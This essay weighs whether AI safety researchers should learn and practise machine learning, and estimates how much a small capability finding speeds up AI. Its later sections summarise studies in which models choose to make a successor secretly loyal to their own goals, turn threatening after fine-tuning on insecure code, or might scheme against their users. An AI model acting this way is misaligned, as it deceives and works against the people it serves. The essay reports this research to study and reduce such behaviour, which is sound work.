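# Should AI safety researchers learn and practise machine learning, and how much could they speed up AI?

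## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of it is about alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. Safety researchers disagree about how close they should come to building AI themselves. Some think nobody can make a technology safe without hands-on experience of it, which in machine learning means training models. But a researcher who trains models may accidentally find ways to make AI stronger or cheaper, and many people in the field fear that such findings lead to dangerous systems sooner, before anyone knows how to control them.

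Suppose a safety researcher at a university trains small language models, programs that learn to produce text, to find out when during training they start to repeat common falsehoods. She trains the same model dozens of times. One week she changes the order of the training text for convenience and discovers by accident that the model reaches its usual quality with about 10% less computation. She could drop her own project for a few months to pursue the finding, tell colleagues about it, post it online, or leave it in her notebook and return to her project.

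Her project is safety research. She did not intend it as *capability research*, which is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. But she may have made a small piece of *algorithmic progress*, an improvement in methods that gives the same AI performance for less computation. A *capability externality* is an increase in general AI capability that safety work causes as a side effect. *Safety and General Capabilities*, in the online textbook AI Safety Book, advises researchers to watch for such externalities.

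Safety research and capability research are hard to separate. The same textbook points out that a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. Research whose results serve both safety and capability is *dual-use research*, and according to the forum post *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, most research is dual-use in practice, whatever its label. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, thinks alignment research simply is capability research. In his view, engineers patch one fault after another, much as they made aircraft safer, and there is no deeper theory to find. That seems too strong as a claim about single findings, since some serve capability alone. The 10% saving, for example, makes training cheaper but teaches the researcher nothing about why models repeat falsehoods.

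### How a frontier model is made

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. A *leading lab* is a company that trains such models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The researcher's small model is far less capable than these models, and her finding can affect the frontier only if somebody at a leading lab learns of it for the first time, tries it on a far larger model, and finds that it works.

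A lab starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. It produces a model that can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so the lab trains it further. People or other models compare its answers, and the training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate higher (the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The model also attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and programming, and the training reinforces successful attempts.

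An outsider's idea could apply to any of these stages. It might concern the choice or order of the text, the design of the network, the algorithm that adjusts the numbers, how to collect feedback, or the tasks and how to grade them. The researcher's trick applies to pretraining, where a 10% saving is worth a lot of money.

Ideas can also enter after training, when people work out how to get more from a finished model. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 forum post, gives the example of "let's think step by step", a phrase that users added to their questions and that took no data centre to try. It looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it helped lead to the reasoning models that labs now train to work through a problem at length before answering. One commenter on the post treats this as something of an exception. Capability researchers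 had told the commenter that training on one type of task usually does little for other tasks, at least at smaller scales, whereas pretraining improves almost everything. The commenter disclaims expertise, and the claim is second-hand. If it is right, how far a contribution reaches depends heavily on the stage at which it enters.

### What one person changes

Suppose the saving does carry over to the largest models, and the researcher has posted her method. Her *marginal contribution* is the difference between what happens with her work and what would have happened without it. If another group would have found the same method six months later, her work makes it available six months early. That brings advanced AI nearer by much less than six months, because the other methods and machines that go into a frontier model still arrive when they would have anyway. *Replaceability* is the degree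 to which others would soon have done the same work. The more replaceable she is, the smaller her marginal contribution, whether helpful or harmful.

She does not know whether the trick will still work at scale. A sensible first guess is the *base rate*, which is how often things of a given kind happen. Here, that is the share of improvements in small models that also helped large ones. She can then adjust that figure if something about her case gives her reason to.

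People in the field usually discuss the harm in terms of *timelines*, their estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Shortening timelines means causing AI to reach that level sooner, which leaves less time for safety research and for governments to act.

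A safety researcher does not have to avoid every speed-up, however. *Differential progress* means advancing safety more than capability. The broader idea is that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the name of this broader idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By this standard, the researcher could accept some capability externality if her work on falsehoods improved safety enough in return. But she would have to measure both on the same scale, and neither has a unit of measurement.

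The last term, *withdrawal*, means staying out of AI work, or keeping results back, for fear of shortening timelines. She has withdrawn in a small way if she leaves the trick in her notebook for that reason, but not if she leaves it there because she is busy. The forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, from October 2023, distinguishes this individual choice from two other ways of slowing AI down, a law that binds everyone and an agreement among the labs to stop together. Somebody can favour a law and still think that individual withdrawal achieves nothing, which is roughly the post's conclusion.

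### The positions

One camp holds that safety researchers should learn machine learning and practise it freely, without worrying that they will speed up AI. Frontier models take computing power and engineering teams that only the leading labs have, so someone with a small model at a university could hardly advance the frontier even if she tried. In a project proposal, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger wrote that the best argument for not worrying is that someone else will probably do the work anyway, likely within six months. Some in this camp would even have newcomers do capability research for a while to help their careers.

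Some people who think about safety work inside the labs also defend the argument. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, as expecting incidental capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress. Conjecture disputes the reasoning. It compares research to a market, which becomes efficient only when well-informed people compete heavily, and says that few machine learning researchers work at the cutting edge. If so, an idea can go unused for years if the one person who might have developed it does not.

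A second camp wants safety researchers to engage with machine learning but to judge each project and publication separately. A long reply under the October 2023 post makes this case well. Its writer publishes some ideas and withholds others, finds this "super annoying and stressful", never learns whether the choices were right, and still prefers it to any blanket rule. The writer also describes an option that the researcher in the example might like. If the builders of AGI are bound to discover an idea, she can keep it private until somebody else publishes it, then discuss it freely.

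The third position is withdrawal, which in its narrowest form means that people who worry about AI should stay out of capability research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publicly asked for this, but explicitly exempted people whose alignment work advances capabilities as a side effect they regret. His request would therefore not have applied to the researcher training her small models. Soares has separately urged people who study the inner workings of AI systems to keep their research closed if it could significantly advance the frontier, and that might well cover her trick. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes a broader view. He considers funding capability work about as bad as doing it, and also worries about promising applications because they attract further investment.

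Much of the disagreement between these camps is about facts, such as how soon others would make the same discovery and whether results from small models matter for large ones. Some of it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because people also differ on how much an extra month is worth and on whether they would rather risk doing harm or risk failing to help.

### How the argument has developed

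In November 2018, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results inside the organisation unless its staff decided to release them, partly because insights into alignment might also help make AI more capable.

Krueger made his proposal during the argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part, in 2019, because it feared misuse. He reported "some amount of consensus", with MIRI as an exception, that safety researchers in mainstream machine learning need not worry much about their effect on capability. Krueger mostly agreed. Out of worry, he had avoided ambitious capability projects that might have been good for his career, and each time he saw someone else do the same thing soon afterwards.

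It bothered Krueger that, as far as he knew, nobody had evaluated the question thoroughly and systematically. The people who held the comfortable view also wanted to continue their research, and might have done so even after seeing a strong case against it. Each of them could also see that no colleague was worried and take that as evidence. Krueger's own experience is some evidence, but it is one person's memory of a few projects. It also leaves out how much later the other people reached the same results, which is what matters for timelines.

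He suggested that one to four people study the question, for as long as six months to two years if it proved tractable, and write practical guidelines. The guidelines would help a safety researcher judge when to be concerned about advancing capability, how serious the concern was, and whether to stop the project or only change how to publish it. The researcher with the 10% saving would want these guidelines. By November 2025 Krueger was hiring for a new nonprofit called Evitable and had published an essay arguing that AI is not inevitable, which is slightly at odds with the idea that someone else will always do it.

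OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March, and safety researchers grew more concerned about timelines. Soares and Mowshowitz made their requests during this period. The backlash came with the October 2023 post, which described a community so afraid of speeding AI up that it was becoming paralysed. That is an opponent's description, and the long reply objected that it exaggerated and treated the community as if everyone in it agreed. The post argued that withdrawal achieved only "a minor slowdown", which did not justify the downsides. But it left readers to judge the size of the slowdown for themselves, so there was still no estimate of this central quantity some four years after Krueger had asked for a proper study.

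By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the research, and the argument reopened in a new form. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) noted that frontier models were helping to develop their successors and asked whether they could help alignment researchers in the same way. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over fears that AI could cause human extinction. The announcement spread widely, and within days the heads of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

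Meanwhile, some safety researchers had deliberately set out to improve a capability. According to WX Blog's *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, Caspar Oesterheld's Acorn team at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is working to make models better at conceptual reasoning, the philosophy-like thinking people need when they can neither run an experiment nor write a proof. A good deal of alignment research seems to depend on it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that weakness in this skill also limits ordinary AI development, so improving it would probably make advanced AI arrive sooner. In late November, williawa (2026) raised a different worry in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps today's somewhat misaligned models from scheming, or secretly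 working against the people who use them.

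## Deciding whether to learn how machine learning works and how AGI might be built

A newcomer to AI safety who fears speeding up AI has to decide whether to learn how machine learning works. People who argue about this often have different activities in mind, such as reading textbooks or inventing a better way to train models, and advice that suits one can be wrong for the other.

### Four activities and their routes to faster AI

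*Studying published methods* means reading papers, textbooks and open code. The leading labs already have this material, and their staff wrote much of it. Reading it cannot speed up AI unless the reader later uses the knowledge.

*Reproducing and training small models* means repeating published experiments on models that fit on one or a few rented chips. A successful repetition gives the labs almost nothing they lacked. The work can still matter if the student happens to find something new, as the researcher with the 10% saving did, or releases code that makes a little-used method much easier for others to adopt.

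*Thinking privately about how AGI might be built* means asking what today's models lack and how somebody might supply it. These ideas can affect AI only if the researcher shares them with someone who is able to act on them.

*Producing new methods* can speed up AI directly, since a leading lab may adopt them. The odds of adoption need a separate estimate.

Confusing the study and practice of machine learning with publishing research can lead people to avoid all three. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* describes students who decide against a doctorate in AI because they would have to publish papers. If they drop the subject altogether to avoid publishing, they also lose the study and practice, which were close to harmless.

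### The argument for learning

The same October 2023 post makes the most ambitious claim, that working out how to build an aligned general intelligence "will necessarily involve knowing how to ...". If so, promising alignment work will also affect capabilities, and anyone who avoids all work that does so will avoid whatever might succeed. A commenter compares safety research to steering wheels and airbags, which nobody refuses to build because they improve cars.

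The commenter admits that the comparison is imperfect, and it seems to support a weaker claim. An airbag designer has to know how fast cars go and what a crash does to a body, but does not have to know how to design an engine. Similarly, a safety researcher has to know how people train current systems and where those systems tend to fail. Whether she also has to know how to build a general intelligence depends on how much it will differ from present models. If it is mostly a larger version of them, she can learn most of what she needs from published methods. If it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, she can only try to think of it herself.

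A more modest claim is that theory goes wrong without contact with real systems. Advocates of hands-on work often cite computer vision. In the 1980s many researchers treated it as applied mathematics and worked on geometry and optimisation, expecting that recognition would follow from good enough theory. In the 2010s neural networks trained on huge collections of labelled images took over, and recognising a cat turned out to need little of that theory. Deep learning practitioners still tend to find out what helps first and explain it later, if at all. The October 2023 post argues that alignment will probably be similar and that anyone theorising apart from a particular AI system is unlikely to solve it, though its writer is "not super confident" and allows that independent theory may prove necessary.

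The history of computer vision also counts against practice. Many people spent the 2000s working daily with real image-recognition systems and tuning them by hand, yet neural networks made most of their techniques obsolete. A researcher can correct her mistakes about current systems by working with them, but she can't learn from that whether the next kind will be similar.

The remaining claim is that practising machine learning lets a researcher test her ideas and makes the builders of AI listen to her. The first part is hard to dispute. On the second, one commenter under the post says that someone has to solve alignment, every frontier lab has to adopt the solution, and nobody can later build an equally powerful system without it. The commenter doubts that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could solve alignment, and is certain it could not achieve the rest.

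But practising machine learning in private doesn't make people listen to a researcher either. Commenters under the post disagree about why Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI professors who warn about the dangers, are credible. One thinks it is because they work outside the top labs, while the post's writer answers that they became credible by publishing capability research. On either account, their standing rests on work that other people could read. This is a reason to publish good research (and perhaps to work at a lab, which is a separate decision), but it does little to justify spending a year on exercises.

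### Three objections

Some people hold that the best alignment work is theoretical and needs no large models. A commenter under the October 2023 post argues that it is safer to heed these theorists' caution. If they are wrong and everyone follows their advice, experimental alignment research slows down, but capability research slows down more. If they are right and everyone ignores them, AI speeds up in exchange for less useful safety work. Another commenter, who wrote the long case-by-case reply under the same post, is also sceptical that alignment research needs cutting-edge models.

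Whether the asymmetry holds depends on who stops which work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety researchers' experiments produce half of all progress on alignment and 1% of progress on capability. If they all stopped, alignment progress would fall to half its current pace and capability progress to 99%. The commenter's conclusion holds only if the people who stop contribute a larger share of capability progress than of alignment progress. That could be true of safety-minded staff who build frontier models, the commenter's main subject, but it is very unlikely to be true of a student with a rented chip. The objection also doesn't apply to studying published methods, because theorists too need to know what their theories are about.

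Another objection is that people who learn to build AI will end up building it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a passage that the post quotes, calls capability work the "default outcome" for people who go into AI in order to help. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, offers a little evidence on this. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% described their current work as alignment research, and one person (1.4%) described it as capability research. MATS later published a correction listing three alumni in capability work, two of whom had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic.

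That rate is low, even if the people who did not reply were several times more likely to have moved into capabilities research. But these alumni had already chosen an alignment programme, while Mowshowitz was talking about people who take jobs in AI generally. The survey suggests that technical training alone does not turn many people committed to alignment into capabilities researchers, but it does not measure the effect of working at a company for several years.

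Learning may also change how dangerous a person thinks AI is. One commenter under the post claims that deep reading in machine learning and neuroscience tends to make people more optimistic, because much of the standard case for doom appeals only to readers without that background. Others dispute that this happens. If it does, students might be learning something true, or they might be absorbing the mood of the people around them. The long reply suggests that anyone inside an AI company should keep asking whether they are absorbing the mood around them, and a student could do the same.

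The objection to private thinking is that a sound theory of how to build AGI would itself be dangerous. The post quotes someone recalling MIRI's reasoning. By this account, Nate Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that seemed useful for both alignment and capability. If MIRI's researchers discussed their work with others in the field, this way of thinking might spread through the alignment community and eventually reach OpenAI. The same person later judged that they had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

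A theory of AGI can do this kind of harm only if it is at least partly right, and presumably most are wrong. But a researcher cannot easily tell whether hers is right. To find out, she would have to train a model that uses the idea, and by then she is producing a new method. Until then, the main downside of thinking is the time it takes, provided she is willing to keep her ideas to herself.

### What hands-on work has found

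Several safety findings from 2026 show what researchers can learn by practising machine learning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. One model read ordinary web text, and another read the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more read ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems acting badly for one model and well for the other.

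The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%, and adding the good examples lowered it to 9%. On topics that no synthetic document had covered, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. All the models then went through the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the good examples.

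The model that had read extra stories of bad AI was slightly worse than the ordinary one at first, at 51%, but better after the assistant training. It is hard to see how anyone would have predicted that without training the models. A weakness of the test is that it records which of two options a small model picks, which is very different from what a capable agent does with real work and tools. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, which comes to $50,000 at $2.50 an hour. A small research group can afford that, though a newcomer cannot. Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training.

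Other findings came from *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples and costs far less than the original training. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on programming examples with security flaws, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. They asked the models to finish 240 harmless-looking sentences, including one that began with somebody betraying the speaker's trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with the end of a friendship, and the copy trained on insecure code completed it with a threat at gunpoint.

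GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it with one random seed but not with another. (The seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples.) Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that they usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. Researchers can only find this simple remedy by looking inside the training process.

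Hands-on work has also shown that some findings were partly illusory. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one 14-billion-parameter model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, as few as 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid improvement disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

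Something similar happened with *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mention it. A "teacher" model told to love wolves writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers starts naming the wolf as its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, showed that this depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is its *rank*. In one set-up, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% before training to 50% with a rank of 32, but only to 22% with a rank of 256, and the effect vanished when the team trained the whole model. It also mostly disappeared if the opening instruction in the test differed from the one used in training.

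Researchers still don't agree on how to explain emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that rival theories are based on different combinations of models, data and training set-ups, so nobody can test them against one another. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets using the same procedure and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in quite different ways.

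These studies are good evidence that safety researchers should train models and learn to do it carefully, since careless experiments also produced some of the illusions. They are weaker evidence that alignment requires knowing how to build AGI, because they all relied on published training methods and none required a theory of general intelligence.

### What practice is worth when agents write the code

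By late 2026 AI agents can do much of the engineering in such experiments, so a newcomer might reasonably ask why she should learn it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the research skills still needed when someone else writes the code. They divide research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and they measured the last two. A "Researcher", either a person or a model, described experiments in words. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results.

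There were eight tasks, drawn from areas such as choosing pretraining data and defending models against hostile prompts. Each run had 40 hours of computation on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They scored a model by its *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs to reach a given score ÷ chip-hours the model needs to reach it

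A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring the computation they used, doubles only about every 15 months.

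So a newcomer should not expect to earn her place by writing training code, or even by running quick experiments to improve a fixed score. The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. In safety research, skipping these repeats can change the conclusion. Three of the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study looked misaligned or safe depending on the seed.

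Safety researchers also seldom start with a reliable score to improve, and often have to devise their own measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks and left the model to work out its own measure of progress, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. Even if it is real, a halving equals only about three months of progress at the recent rate, so it would be unwise to base a career choice on it.

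Originality is a less convincing human advantage than it sounds. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by how new they were, and found no invented components in the AI models' submissions or the human experts'. Most people and most of the better models combined known techniques, which also hints that a short project on one chip rarely yields a fundamentally new idea.

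TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to it by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers would agree with them on an estimated 77%. This comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because the researchers could talk in pairs and the models could not. One of *TASTE*'s creators confirmed in the discussion under it that the researchers agreed more often than chance only after these talks, and only where they felt strongly confident. Human judgement about which safety problems matter is probably still of some value, but the researchers themselves often disagree about it.

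Practice, then, still gives a newcomer mainly the ability to check results. She needs enough experience to notice a missing comparison or an improvement no larger than the noise, and she may not get it if an agent does all her exercises. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials of how AI help affects learning. Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in a trial with 211 people that AI help raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In both trials, people who used the AI for explanations remembered more than people who let it do the work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may have arisen because keener learners asked for more explanations.

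### An order of study

A newcomer can start by writing a small neural network, including the loop that feeds it examples and adjusts its numbers. An AI assistant can explain each step, but she should write the code herself. She can also read about how developers turn a pretrained network into an assistant. Open projects such as OLMo publish far more of the details than the leading labs do.

After that she can reproduce a published safety result. Subliminal learning is a good choice because Nief and colleagues did much of their work on a model with only 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 number sequences for each dataset. She could vary the rank and the seed, then change the opening instruction and see whether the preference disappears. After doing one reproduction mostly by hand, she could give a second to an agent and check its work for mistakes, such as answers of unequal length.

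By then she will probably have opinions about how AGI might be built. She would benefit from writing them down privately, along with what would show each to be wrong, because they will affect which safety problems she thinks are urgent. She can then choose her own research question, preferably after arguing about it with someone more experienced, and let AI agents do most of the coding.

Up to this stage the labs could have learned almost nothing from her. One commenter under the October 2023 post thinks that people early in their careers need to worry least about side effects on capability, because too much worry may paralyse them, and that they should grow more careful as they advance. Seniority is only a rough guide, though, since a beginner can make a discovery by luck. Speeding up AI first becomes a real concern when she is about to use or share a result that nobody has published and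 that would make models in general more capable or cheaper. In the example, this happened the week she changed the order of her training text.

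## Estimating how much a small contribution speeds up AI

The researcher who found the 10% saving can roughly estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive if she posted it. The estimate depends on the chance that the trick works on a frontier model, the chance that a lab then adopts it, how much time it would save, and how much of that time others would have saved anyway by finding the same thing. She will not know any of these well, but there is decent evidence on the first.

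### How often improvements survive a test by other people

Nearly every modern language model is a Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. People have since proposed many changes to it, usually in papers that report an improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of these changes in a single codebase to see which helped under the same conditions.

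Their standard model had 223 million parameters. They trained each variant on the same web text for the same number of steps, without adjusting the training settings for each one. Most variants had about the same number of parameters or used about the same number of calculations. They compared the variants by *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, then by how well they did on language tasks such as summarising and translation.

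Most of the changes did not meaningfully help. Of the 51 variants, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the standard model, and even that count overstates the field's success. Five of the 15 were versions of one idea, a small change to the units inside the network. Several others used many more parameters or ran more slowly, and some came from people working in the same codebase that the team used for the test.

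To check that it had built the other changes correctly, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct. The team also tested 25 configurations of one disappointing design. Two beat the first attempt, but neither matched the standard model.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer ideas and bigger models. They compared 19 changes with a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters, using average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They trained the standard model with three different seeds to measure how much the score varied by chance, and set a strict threshold because one or two of the 19 changes would probably look good through luck. Two changes passed and five were clearly harmful. At 3 billion parameters, training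 with one of the two that passed broke down on all three seeds.

That leaves one success in 19, or about 5%. The successful change raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. The true rate at the frontier could be lower, since frontier models are far larger and other changes may stop working at that size. It could be higher, because Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change, and one combination with no clear benefit at the smaller size ranked first at the larger size.

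The same thing has happened with optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, although several papers claimed that a rival trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers on models of four sizes, and found that part of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. The best rivals were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

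*An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon, one of those rivals, cut training time by 21% in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. That is a speed-up of 1.26 times, but not all of it carried over to larger models.

But some innovations become more valuable with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers displaced, at a range of sizes and extrapolated the trends to 2023 computing budgets.

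By this estimate, these innovations could account for a 3,360-fold improvement. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it is trained on contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally. Most of the others contributed less than a factor of 1.5 each.

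The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters and the rest is extrapolation. But it is fairly clear that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with the level of performance required, since it grew from 8 times to 29 times within the experiments themselves. Tests on small models can therefore miss a very important idea, as well as exaggerate a minor one.

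### Choosing which cases to compare

The 5% comes from a *reference class* (the set of cases used to calculate a base rate) of changes that somebody had already published with evidence of a gain. The rate would be much lower across all machine learning papers, because most do not propose a general way to make training cheaper. It would presumably be lower still for safety papers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 safety projects happen to find a way to make a small model cheaper to train, and that one of those 20 findings also works at scale. The success rate is then 0.1% per project and 5% per finding, which is 50 times higher. A student deciding whether to enter the field should use the 0.1%, while a researcher who already has a finding should use the 5%.

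Her trick also differs from the changes in these tests because it concerns the training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models. That might justify a figure above 5%. But Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for poor text. They also compared different collections of text without studying the order in which a model reads the text.

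So she could start with an estimate of 5% and treat anything from 1% to 20% as plausible. Unlike most people with a promising result, she has trained the same model dozens of times, so she can tell whether 10% is more than the ordinary difference between two runs.

### The formula and a worked example

With the chance that the trick works as p(works at scale), her estimate is:

expected speed-up = p(works at scale) × p(adopted) × d × c

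Here p(adopted) is the chance that a leading lab uses the trick if it works, d is the time the trick saves, and c is the share of that time left after allowing for others who would have found the trick anyway.

To work out d, she can ask how long the field normally takes to make an equal amount of progress. Let g be the factor by which her trick improves efficiency, and r the factor by which everyone's methods together improve in a year. After d years, ordinary progress amounts to r multiplied by itself d times, or r^d. Setting r^d equal to g gives:

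d = ln(g) ÷ ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For r she can use a figure from Ho and colleagues, who put the results of many benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Her trick gives a g of about 1.1, so d is 0.0953 ÷ 1.792, or 0.053 years, which is about 19 days. In other words, the field as a whole finds another 10% every 19 days.

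All the other inputs are illustrative. Suppose the chances are 5% that the trick works at scale and 10% that a lab then adopts it, and that c is 0.2:

0.05 × 0.10 × 19.4 days × 0.2 = 0.0194 days, or about 28 minutes

The 28 minutes are an average. On these numbers, her trick has no effect 995 times in 1,000, and the other five times it makes AGI arrive about four days sooner.

The calculation so far ignores the possibility that her work leads to something much bigger than a 10% saving. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would bring AGI forward by six months before allowing for other people, again with a c of 0.2:

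0.001 × 183 days × 0.2 = 0.0366 days, or about 53 minutes

Her expected total is then about 81 minutes, and roughly two-thirds of it comes from an outcome she will almost certainly never see. Both figures depend on the 1 in 1,000 chance, which is the least certain number in the estimate. With r at 6, a six-month advance requires a method that makes training about 2.4 times as efficient, and Gundlach and colleagues found very few such methods. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the large case would add only five minutes, and most of the total would come from the ordinary one. The best guide to this chance is the record of safety work that made AI much more capable.

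The estimate of d may also be too high, because improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured separately and expected a factor of 21.7 over their LSTM, but a model with all the improvements gained only a factor of 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, that is a third less than expected. If her trick overlapped with a lab's existing methods to the same degree, d would be about 13 days.

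A more basic assumption is that AGI will arrive once training reaches a certain level of efficiency and computing power. If AGI is instead delayed by the lack of a new idea or by an unfinished data centre, a 10% saving on training may not bring it any nearer.

### Different estimates of the yearly rate

Different ways of measuring r give quite different answers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold figure, put it at 2.83 a year for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues get about 2.1 for the same years. Multiplying Patel and Han's two factors and spreading the product over six years gives about 1.9. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that AI companies now see tenfold gains a year.

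| Source of r | r per year | Time saved by a 10% gain (d) | Expected speed-up from the 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 55 days | 79 minutes |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 47 days | 68 minutes |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.83 | 33 days | 48 minutes |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 19 days | 28 minutes |
| Rumours reported by Davidson | 10 | 15 days | 22 minutes |

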